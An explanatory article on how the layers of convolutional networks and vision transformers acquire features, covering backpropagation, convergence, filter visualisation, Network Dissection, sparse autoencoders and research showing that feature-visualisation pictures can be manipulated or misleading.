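# How the layers of a neural network learn features: evidence from filters, weights and activations

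## What is a layer, and what changes when it learns?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer does a simple calculation on the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the results on. The calculation depends on weights, which are numbers that usually start at random values and that training gradually adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies which properties of the input, called features, each layer should respond to. But through training, the layers near the input (early layers) come to respond to different features than the layers near the output (late layers). Researchers study how the layers acquire their features and whether the early layers finish learning before the late ones.

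### What a layer computes

The basic unit of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more adjustable number (the bias) and puts the total through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. If the weights of each neuron form one row of a matrix, the whole layer fits on one line, here in the notation of *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026):

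h^l = σ(W^l h^(l−1) + b^l)

Here h^(l−1) is the list of activations from the layer below, W^l are the weights, b^l are the biases, and σ is the activation function. Without σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so adding layers would not expand what the network can compute.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every activation from the layer below. This uses more weights than images need, because an edge looks much the same wherever it occurs. A convolutional layer reduces the number of weights in two ways, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists as local connectivity (each neuron receives only a small patch of the input) and weight sharing (the same weights are used at every position). The shared block of weights is called the filter, or kernel. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin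 and Visin, 2016) describes the filter as sliding across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies every filter weight by the input value under it and sums the products. The sums form a new image-like grid called a feature map, and each filter produces its own. Written out as an ordinary weight matrix, a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image has 64 entries, of which 28 are zero and the other 36 repeat the same nine weights.

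Many networks place pooling layers, which have no weights, between convolutional layers. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window. This shrinks the map, and the output often stays the same when the pattern shifts slightly.

A neuron in the first convolutional layer depends on a patch of the image as large as its filter. A neuron in the second depends on a patch of first-layer outputs, each of which already covers a patch of the image, so its reach is wider. The region of the image that can affect a neuron is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a simple stack of layers with filter widths k and strides s (the stride is the distance the filter moves between positions):

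r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Two 3×3 layers with stride 1 have a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. Adding a 2×2 pooling step with stride 2 between them widens it to 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels. These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the distribution of influence within the field approaches a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the field matters in practice.

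The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, three weight matrices turn every vector into a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the second token's value passes to the first. In the feed-forward part, each vector goes separately through two more matrices. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) gives one version of this step as W₂·relu(W₁x). The layer adds each part's output to the existing vectors. A single attention step can bring in information from far back in the text, so depth does not widen the field of view as it does in a convolutional network, where filters slide over neighbouring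 pixels.

### One filter and one step of learning

We can apply a 3×3 filter with columns of −1s, 0s and 1s to two patches of a greyscale image in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright.

```
filter         edge patch     flat patch
-1  0  1        0  0  1        1  1  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1        1  1  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1        1  1  1
```

On the edge patch, only the right-hand column contributes, and the response is 3. On the flat patch, the left and right columns cancel, and the response is 0. The mirror image of the edge, bright on the left, gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right.

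Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. Backpropagation works layer by layer from the output back to the input, computing how the loss would change if each neuron's weighted sum were slightly higher. That rate of change is the neuron's error signal. To get from one layer to the layer below, backpropagation multiplies the error signals by the same weights that carried the activations forward, and sets the signal to zero wherever a ReLU was off. The gradient for a weight is its neuron's error signal times the activation that came in through that weight. A gradient step multiplies this gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight.

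Suppose the filter responds to the edge patch and its error signal is −0.5, meaning that a stronger response would have lowered the loss. The gradient is −0.5 for the three weights over bright pixels and 0 for the other six. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step raises each of the three weights, which form the right-hand column, from 1 to 1.05. The response to the same patch rises from 3 to 3.15.

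This has a side effect, because the columns no longer cancel and the flat patch now gives 0.15. Say that the next example contains the flat patch, with an error signal of +0.5. The step subtracts 0.05 from all nine weights and leaves columns of −1.05, −0.05 and 1.00. The response to the edge is back at 3, while the sum on the flat patch is −0.3, which ReLU cuts to 0. Over the two steps the filter has changed by 0.05 times the edge patch minus 0.05 times the flat patch, and by nothing else. (A real convolutional filter sits at many positions at once, and its update adds up the contributions from all of them.)

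Training repeats such steps many thousands of times, each usually based on an average over a small batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Researchers can follow the process by saving copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way.

### What the weights absorb

The bookkeeping of the two steps holds in general. Irie and colleagues write the weights of any linear layer after gradient descent as

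W = W₀ + Σ_t e_t x_tᵀ

where W₀ holds the starting weights, x_t is the layer's t-th training input, and e_t is the error signal with the minus sign and the learning rate already included. They trace the identity to work from the 1960s. One consequence is that an input with no overlap with any training input (at right angles to all of them, in geometric terms) gets the response W₀x, exactly as if the layer had never trained. The identity belongs to plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, blur it somewhat.

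A filter therefore absorbs statistics of its inputs. Patterns that recur with a consistent error signal add up over training, and patterns whose error signals keep changing sign cancel. In a network without activation functions it is possible to say exactly which statistics count. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) analyses such a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, and the updates of both weight matrices contain the same factor:

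Σ y xᵀ − W Σ x xᵀ

Here x is an input, y the correct output, and W the product of the two weight matrices. The first sum measures how the outputs relate to the inputs, and the second measures how the inputs relate to one another. If the averages are subtracted first, the second sum is proportional to the covariance of the inputs. Two pixels have positive covariance if they tend to be brighter than average in the same images, and negative covariance if one tends to be bright when the other is dark. The linear network can learn only from these two sums. Nonlinear networks also use patterns among three or more pixels, though not necessarily from the start of training.

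Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to split such tables and weight matrices into simpler pieces. Each piece pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength, called the singular value. The edge filter, read as a 3×3 matrix, is a single piece of strength √6, or about 2.45, because all its rows repeat the pattern −1, 0, 1. The weight change from a single example to a fully connected layer is also a single piece, an error pattern times an input pattern. A trained weight matrix is the sum of many such changes, and where the same few patterns recur, a few large singular values can stand out.

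For the first layer, the inputs x_t are the training images, which are the same in every epoch. Later layers receive activations from an earlier layer that is still learning. In the example, the same patch produced 3 before the first step and 3.15 after it, so a second-layer neuron would have received a different input from the same image. Early layers also depend on later ones, because their error signals pass back through the later layers' weights.

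Many training runs use weight decay, a constant slight pull of every weight toward zero, which can erase the starting weights W₀. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) considers weights that have stopped changing. The pull toward zero must then balance the average of error signal times input, so the weights equal that average, up to sign and scale. From this the paper derives a formula for WᵀW, the matrix that describes which input directions a layer amplifies. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), the two sides of the formula were highly correlated at the end of training.

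An older conjecture, the Neural Feature Ansatz from *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), relates the same matrix to the input directions that most affect the output. It holds in many trained networks, but in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) construct nonlinear networks that violate it while fitting their training data arbitrarily well. The update rule is exact, but there is still no general account of what the updates add up to. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) count how networks extract statistics from labelled examples among the most important unsolved problems in supervised learning.

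### Two meanings of "converged"

Papers describe a layer as converged in two senses. Weight convergence means that the layer's weights have stopped changing or are close to their final values, and researchers test for it by comparing the weights at successive checkpoints. Representation convergence means that the layer's activations on a fixed set of inputs no longer change substantially. To test for it, researchers run the same inputs through each checkpoint and compare the activations.

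A layer's weights can change without changing the information it carries, most plainly when two neurons trade places. Suppose neuron 1 holds the vertical-edge filter and neuron 2 holds a horizontal-edge filter. If we swap them, along with the weights the next layer applies to their outputs, two rows of the weight matrix look completely different, but the network computes the same function and the layer carries the same information in a different order. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with this observation in 1990, and *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) extends it to the filters of a convolutional network. A layer with 64 filters has 64 factorial equivalent orderings, about 10⁸⁹. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to swap two neurons cleanly during a run. The problem arises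 mainly when researchers compare separate runs, because two networks can learn the same filters and have weights that look unrelated.

Rescaling, by contrast, can happen gradually within one run. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explains that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function of a ReLU network. For example, doubling the edge filter changes its output from 3 to 6, and halving the next layer's weight on that output cancels the change.

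Whether the representation has changed in that case depends on how we measure it. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, describe a layer by a table of similarities between its responses to every pair of inputs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this table, but rescaling or duplicating them does. For XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they built small ReLU networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated similarity tables. "Stopped changing in substance" therefore needs a definition, and measures of representation similarity differ in which changes they ignore.

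Weights also tend to keep moving after performance has levelled off, so their movement alone doesn't show that a layer is still learning. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) describes a tiny XOR network whose loss was close to zero after about 80,000 epochs, but whose weights and biases kept drifting. This is presumably because a sigmoid neuron's output can approach 1 but never reach it, so slightly larger weights always bring it slightly nearer its target. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) found that weights moved a long way even while the loss appeared settled, crossing flat regions where many different weights do equally well. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) note in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* that, in practice, the weights of networks trained on random batches often oscillate indefinitely.

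Unchanging weights don't necessarily mean that a layer has finished learning. Experts using *DeepTracker* (2018), a tool for visualising the training of convolutional networks, found two filters whose weights never changed during training. Judged by their weights, these filters had converged immediately, but they had learned nothing, and the experts removed them to make the model faster and smaller. A ReLU that outputs zero on every input would produce this behaviour, because its error signal would also always be zero. Weights also change more slowly in every layer when the learning rate falls, as it does by design toward the end of most training runs. A late layer's representation can change even while its weights stay fixed, because learning in the layers below it changes its activations on a given image.

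## What do the filters in each layer respond to?

The filters of the first layer are the easiest part of a convolutional network to inspect, because we can display them as images. A first-layer filter has one weight per colour channel for each pixel it covers, and these weights can serve as the pixel's red, green and blue values. The image shows what the filter responds to, because among patches with the same overall contrast, the weighted sum is largest for the patch whose pattern matches the weights. For example, the edge filter with columns of −1s, 0s and 1s looks like a dark-to-bright edge.

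Most first-layer filters in image networks are Gabor filters or colour-contrast filters. Gabor filters contain short light and dark bands at a particular angle and respond to edges at that angle. Colour-contrast filters respond where one colour meets a very different one, such as blue next to yellow. Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, because a single filter followed by a ReLU does not respond to the same edge with light and dark swapped.

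From the second layer on, a filter's weights apply to the previous layer's feature maps instead of to pixels. If the first layer has 96 filters, each second-layer filter consists of 96 small grids of weights, one for each first-layer feature map, so it can't be shown directly as an image with three colour channels. A weighted sum of the first-layer filters doesn't show what a second-layer unit detects either, because ReLU and max pooling come between the layers. Pooling often removes the effect of small shifts, so no single pixel pattern represents what the unit detects. Researchers have instead searched for existing images that activate a unit, traced activations back to the pixels, and computed new images.

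### Collecting the strongest inputs

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through a trained network, record one unit's activation at every position, and keep the images with the highest values (often the top nine), cropped to the unit's receptive field. Researchers then look for what the crops have in common.

The image crops that activate a unit most strongly are easy to interpret because they are real images, but they also contain much that is unrelated to the unit. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows a late unit whose top crops seem to have little in common. The objects in the foreground differ, and the unit responds to the grass behind them.

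A unit can also respond to more than its top images show. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that displays every activation live while a user holds things up to a webcam. In the fifth convolutional layer of the network, the top nine images for one channel were all human faces, but the channel also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Another channel's top nine images showed dog faces and no flowers, yet it responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The network was trained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It learned to detect faces although ImageNet has no face class, and a face is useful evidence for some of the classes it does have.

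### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which part of an image had caused a given activation. They used a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers of the trained network in reverse and learns nothing itself. The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass. During this pass, each max-pooling layer stores a "switch" for every window, recording which position held the largest value. The researchers then choose one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and repeat three operations until they reach the pixels:

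1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position recorded by its switch and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
2. Rectification applies a ReLU, so that the reconstruction, like a real feature map, contains no negative values.
3. Filtering applies the transposed version of the layer's filters, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. An activation of 3 adds three times the filter's pattern to the patch it came from.

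The switches make the unpooling step possible, because pooling itself discards the positions:

```
window       switch       unpooled
1  3         .  x         0  3
0  2         .  .         0  0
```

For the edge filter, an activation of 3 produces a patch with columns of −3, 0 and 3, which is again a dark-to-bright edge. In higher layers, the result resembles a small piece of the original image in which the structures that contributed most stand out. Signals travel down through the deconvolutional network almost as error signals do in backpropagation, except at the ReLU step. Backpropagation stops a signal wherever the ReLU was off in the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network stops it wherever the signal itself is negative. Since the switches come from one particular image, the picture explains only one activation, not the unit's behavior in general. Zeiler and Fergus therefore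 showed nine pictures per unit, one for each of its nine strongest activations on the validation images, next to the original patches.

Their main network had eight layers: five convolutional, two fully connected and an output layer. They trained it on ImageNet for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on a single graphics processor. For a random selection of units, the pictures showed the following:

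- Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours.
- Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text.
- Layer 4 varied more and was more specific to particular classes, with units for dog faces and birds' legs.
- Layer 5 responded to whole objects in widely differing poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

To check that their visualization of a feature map showed what really activated it, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the input image. When the square covered the region shown in the visualization, the feature map's activity dropped sharply.

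Zeiler and Fergus also made pictures at eight moments of training, from epoch 1 to epoch 64. The early layers seemed to converge within a few epochs, while the features of the late layers developed only after 40 to 50. This result anticipates later claims that layers converge from the bottom up, but the evidence is limited. Each picture shows only a unit's strongest activation across the whole training set at that epoch. If two images activate a unit almost equally, a tiny change in the weights can switch the picture from one to the other, and Zeiler and Fergus attribute the sudden jumps in their pictures to such switches. A unit's response to every other image could also change while the top image stays the same. They compared the pictures by eye, for a random subset of units, and published none from between epochs 40 and 64. The pictures therefore don't establish that the weights or the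 representations converged, although the gap between a few epochs and 40 is large.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet, the network that had set the ImageNet record in 2012. Its 11×11-pixel first-layer filters captured very fine and very coarse patterns but few of medium scale. The second layer showed artefacts caused by the first layer's stride of 4, which skips too many positions to represent fine patterns faithfully. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the artefacts in the second layer disappeared. The top-5 error (how often the correct class is missing from the network's five best guesses) fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. The changes to the first layer may not explain the whole improvement, because the new network also had denser connections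 in layers 3 to 5. The pictures also showed that a few first-layer filters grew during training until they dominated the others, so they limited how large the weights in each convolutional filter could grow.

### Computing an image that activates a unit

Activation maximisation reverses the roles of weights and pixels in training. The weights stay fixed, and gradient steps change the image so that a chosen unit's activation rises. Researchers had used the idea since 2009. Yosinski and colleagues write the goal as

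x* = argmax_x (a_i(x) − R(x))

where x is the image, a_i(x) is the activation of unit i, and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, called a regulariser. In practice they start from some initial image and alternate between a gradient step and a small correction r:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a_i/∂x)

The derivative ∂a_i/∂x, which backpropagation computes, gives the effect of each pixel on the activation, and η is the step size. For a first-layer filter whose ReLU is on, this derivative is the filter itself. Each step therefore adds a little of the filter to the image, and the contrast would grow forever without a correction. Suppose r multiplies all pixels by 0.9 and η is 0.1. The image stops changing when x = 0.9(x + 0.1w), where w is the filter, which gives x = 0.9w. This is the same picture of the filter that we could have read directly from the weights. The method becomes useful in higher layers,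 where the weights can't provide such a picture.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) also describes images that maximise a whole channel, a whole layer, or the score of an output class, rather than one unit at one position. For classes, maximising the raw score gave better images than maximising the final probability. One likely reason is that the probability of a class also rises when the evidence for the other classes falls, so the image need not show the class.

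Without a regulariser, the method fails in higher layers. The image fills with noise and fine repetitive patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to pooling and to strides greater than 1, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but doesn't fully explain it. Much of the research on the method has therefore gone into regularisers.

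Yosinski and colleagues combined four regularisers. One shrinks all pixel values slightly at each step, as in the example above, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate. Another blurs the image to remove fine patterns, but blurring and similar penalties also suppress real edges. A different approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. The strongest regularisers use a second network trained on real images to keep the result realistic. They produce the most photographic pictures, but may make it unclear which details come from the unit and which from the second network.

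Activation maximisation is better than collecting images at separating what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. However, it usually shows only one extreme case. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by computing several images at once and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For one unit, the single image had suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The real images that activated it most strongly included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious common feature. Units like this suggest that a single unit is not always the right thing to visualise.

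### From edges to objects in GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) is the most thoroughly illustrated of these networks. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* contains pictures of every unit in the network's nine later layers, from 3a to 5b. In 2020, researchers sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers by hand into families of similar features, using optimised images, dataset examples that strongly activated the units, and the connections between units. Together these sources cover all the layers, and both include 3a and 3b.

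| Layer | What its units typically respond to |
|---|---|
| First convolution | Edges at particular angles, colour contrasts |
| Second convolution | Edges, with less regard to exact position or to which side is dark |
| Third convolution | Lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| 3a | Curves, small circles, triangles, more textures |
| 3b | Boundaries of objects, spirals, fur, eyes, crude small heads |
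| 4a | Dog eyes, text, bookshelves, birds |
| 4b | Billiard balls, buildings, trees against sky and ground |
| 4c | Wheels, houses, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | Animal snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| 4e | Particular animal species, turtle shells, cat fur |
| 5a | Candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | Mostly collages that are hard to interpret |

The features progress clearly from edges through textures and parts to objects, but these stages overlap. Layer 3b has crude head detectors alongside units that compare the colour at the centre of a patch with the colour around it. Texture units appear as late as layer 4e, where they respond to complicated textures such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. Only about a quarter of the units in the third convolution respond mainly to lines.

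Units don't always become easier to describe with depth. From 4d onward, more units respond to several unrelated things. In 4e, the combinations can be odd even when the things look alike. For example, one unit responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. In 5b, just before the output, most units don't correspond to any meaningful concept.

Grouping units in the early layers into families is also partly a matter of judgement. Researchers spent only a few minutes on some units, and some families were just convenient groupings. The appendix mentions mainly textures in layers 3a and 3b, but researchers who studied the same units more closely found circles, boundaries and heads.

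### Counting detectors with Network Dissection

Interpreting pictures by eye is slow and leaves room for wishful thinking. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a set of labelled images instead of a human viewer. It combined several existing datasets into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The labels for most concepts mark exactly which pixels belong to them.

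The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline one of these concepts. It runs all the Broden images through the network and finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the area above that level. The score for a unit k and a concept c is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

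M_k is the marked area, L_c is the area labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images that have labels of the relevant type. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels in total, the concept covers 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 300 / 2,700, or 0.11. A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the label of the best-matching concept. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the marked area is small by construction. Even a unit that fired only inside a concept covering 5% of all pixels would score 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

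In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts, colour and texture concepts dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*). The counts for each layer include units for which human raters confirmed a written description, so they are based on people's judgement rather than the IoU score.

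| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units / all units | 57/96 | 126/256 | 247/384 | 258/384 | 194/256 |

Colour accounts for 63% of the interpretable units in layer 1 and 6% in layer 5. The share for objects rises from 4% to 59%, and most of that increase occurs by layer 3. Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5, so the labels were less reliable near the input.

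Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the IoU score to VGG-16, a scene classifier with 13 convolutional layers, with the cut-off at the top 1% of activations. The last convolutional layer had detectors for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The layer two before it had detectors for 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, so parts peaked slightly before objects. To test whether the network relied on these detectors, they set to zero the 20 of the last layer's 512 units that were most important for recognising ski resorts. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, while its accuracy over all scenes barely changed. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

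The features a network learns, and the layers where they appear, depend on its task. In a network that generated pictures of kitchens, the same study found the most object and part units in layer 5 of 15. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour.

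Zhou and colleagues also counted detectors during training, though only in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 steps, which at 256 images per step is roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Units did not generally start as texture or material detectors and later become object detectors, although the sequence across layers might suggest that they would. Some units did change what they detected. For example, one detected roads before cars, and another detected roads before aeroplanes. Object detectors could appear this early even though Zeiler and Fergus saw features in later layers develop only after 40 epochs, because a detector can pass the 0.04 threshold long before it stops changing. Because the counts cover a single layer, they don't show whether earlier layers finished first.

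The method has two limits that shaped later work. First, it can find only the concepts on its list. In GoogLeNet's layer 3b, for example, one unit's best match was "cat", but closer inspection suggested that it detected whiskers pointing left. Second, the method examines units one at a time. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones, the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%, even though the layer contained the same information. The network's individual units were therefore easier to interpret than random mixtures of them, but other networks may not keep their features in single units.

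### What researchers find in current vision models

Activation maximisation is still used on convolutional networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies it to the intermediate layers of MobileNet and ResNet50V2 and again describes features that become richer with depth. Many current vision models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches as tokens. Neurons in these transformers respond to mixtures of unrelated things more often than those in convolutional networks, and optimised images of their features tend to be less informative than real examples.

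Researchers now often look for features in directions that combine many neurons. To find these directions, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used this method on three transformers: one trained on image labels, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). The researchers described about 6,600 features by hand. When they and 16 non-experts rated features and raw neurons without knowing which was which, both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those near the first or last layer.

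Early layers again responded to colours and lines, and later layers to objects and other meaningful concepts. Curve detectors in the second layer responded to particular angles and together covered all of them, much as in convolutional networks. Other findings reflected the transformer's design. Some early features responded to a fixed row, column or patch of the image, whatever it contained. One early feature detected L-shaped corners that fell inside a single patch but missed the same corners when they were split between patches. A filter that slides across the image does not have this problem.

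Results from early layers are less clear in larger models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained an autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model and found little feature activation in the early ones. Features that covered broad categories became more common in later layers. However, a score based on categories would be low for features that respond to a corner or a colour, so it can't show whether early layers lack simple features.

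Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed features across both layers and epochs. They trained autoencoders at many checkpoints and counted two features as similar if they ranked the same images in a similar order. Features often moved between layers, mostly early in training and more often toward the input than the output, so a feature first visible only in late layers could become detectable in earlier ones. The late layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than the early ones, the opposite of the order that Zeiler and Fergus had seen. But the two studies measured different things. Järve and colleagues call a feature stable if it stays near one layer, and they analysed only the transformer's summary token, which gathers information from the whole image for classification. Edge and colour features held in the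 separate patches could have settled early without appearing in their data.

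## How far can pictures of features be trusted?

An optimised picture of a unit directly shows only that the picture activates the unit strongly. Researchers usually also conclude that the unit detects the pictured pattern in ordinary photographs. To do so, they must assume that the network processes the synthetic picture much as it processes photographs, and that the unit's strongest response is a good guide to its other responses. Neither assumption is guaranteed, because activation maximisation searches through all possible images, including ones that no camera would produce.

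### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose pictures had nothing to do with how they processed photographs. One of their constructions, the fooling circuit, starts from two existing units of GoogLeNet: F, which detects feathers, and D, which detects doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and wired up three new units:

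B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant, say 100. On a photograph, E is 1, so B receives D − 100, which the ReLU sets to 0, while C passes on F unchanged. Unit A therefore responds to feathers but not to doughnuts. On a synthetic image, E is 0, which shuts off C and lets D through. The gradient then flows only through D, so activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut. The picture suggests that A is a doughnut detector, although no photograph of a doughnut activates it.

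The circuit works because optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. The classifier distinguished photographs from the images produced during optimisation with 99.49% accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues used copies of the circuit to shuffle the pictures of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. When they replaced D with a filter whose weights contained the Mona Lisa, the optimised picture showed the painting.

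Another construction needs no classifier. Optimised images usually drive a unit to much higher activations than photographs do, so the researchers added a filter with a bias so negative that it stayed inactive on photographs. It switched on only when an optimised image pushed the activation above the levels photographs produce, and it then largely determined what the picture showed. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units produced nearly the same picture, while accuracy on ImageNet did not change.

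Both methods require someone to tamper with the network, and an inspector who knew about a particular trick could look for it. They matter mainly to auditors who examine a network that somebody else trained. But they also show that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

### Which path does a synthetic image take?

An ordinary network has no deliberately added second path, but synthetic images may still activate different units than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unmodified GoogLeNet, using units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. If the optimised picture for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

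The researchers made ten pictures for each of ten random classes. In every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a picture and those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the correlations so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a synthetic picture of a cat resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The unfamiliarity of the synthetic pictures alone doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers also ran the network on photographs from NINCO, a dataset with none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two of these photographs from the same class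 produced much more similar activations than a synthetic picture and a matching photograph did.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers one visualisation method and the output units of one network. The check doesn't cover pictures of features in middle layers, such as a fur detector, which pass through fewer layers. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so a picture with paws and ears in unusual places might score low even if it activated the right filters. Still, a similarity near 0 in layers that respond to textures and object parts is a serious problem for anyone using a class picture to explain those layers.

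### What a maximum can guarantee

A better optimiser wouldn't remove the second assumption, that the strongest response is a good guide to the others. Suppose we know exactly which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and both activation values. Geirhos and colleagues ask whether we can then predict the unit's response to a new image. Their proof uses pairs of functions that share a minimum and a maximum but differ in between. With a single number as the input, one such pair looks like this:

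| Input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two units both have a minimum of 0 at input 0 and a maximum of 1 at input 1. A visualisation that reports only these extremes is correct for both, even if one unit outputs 0 at input 0.5 and the other outputs 1. Small ReLU networks can compute both functions, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help predict its response. Without further information, no method can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint of the range, which is wrong by at most half the range. Nor can any method guarantee a correct prediction of whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

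The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. A known, sufficiently low limit on how fast the function can change also helps answer the cruder question. The same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most.

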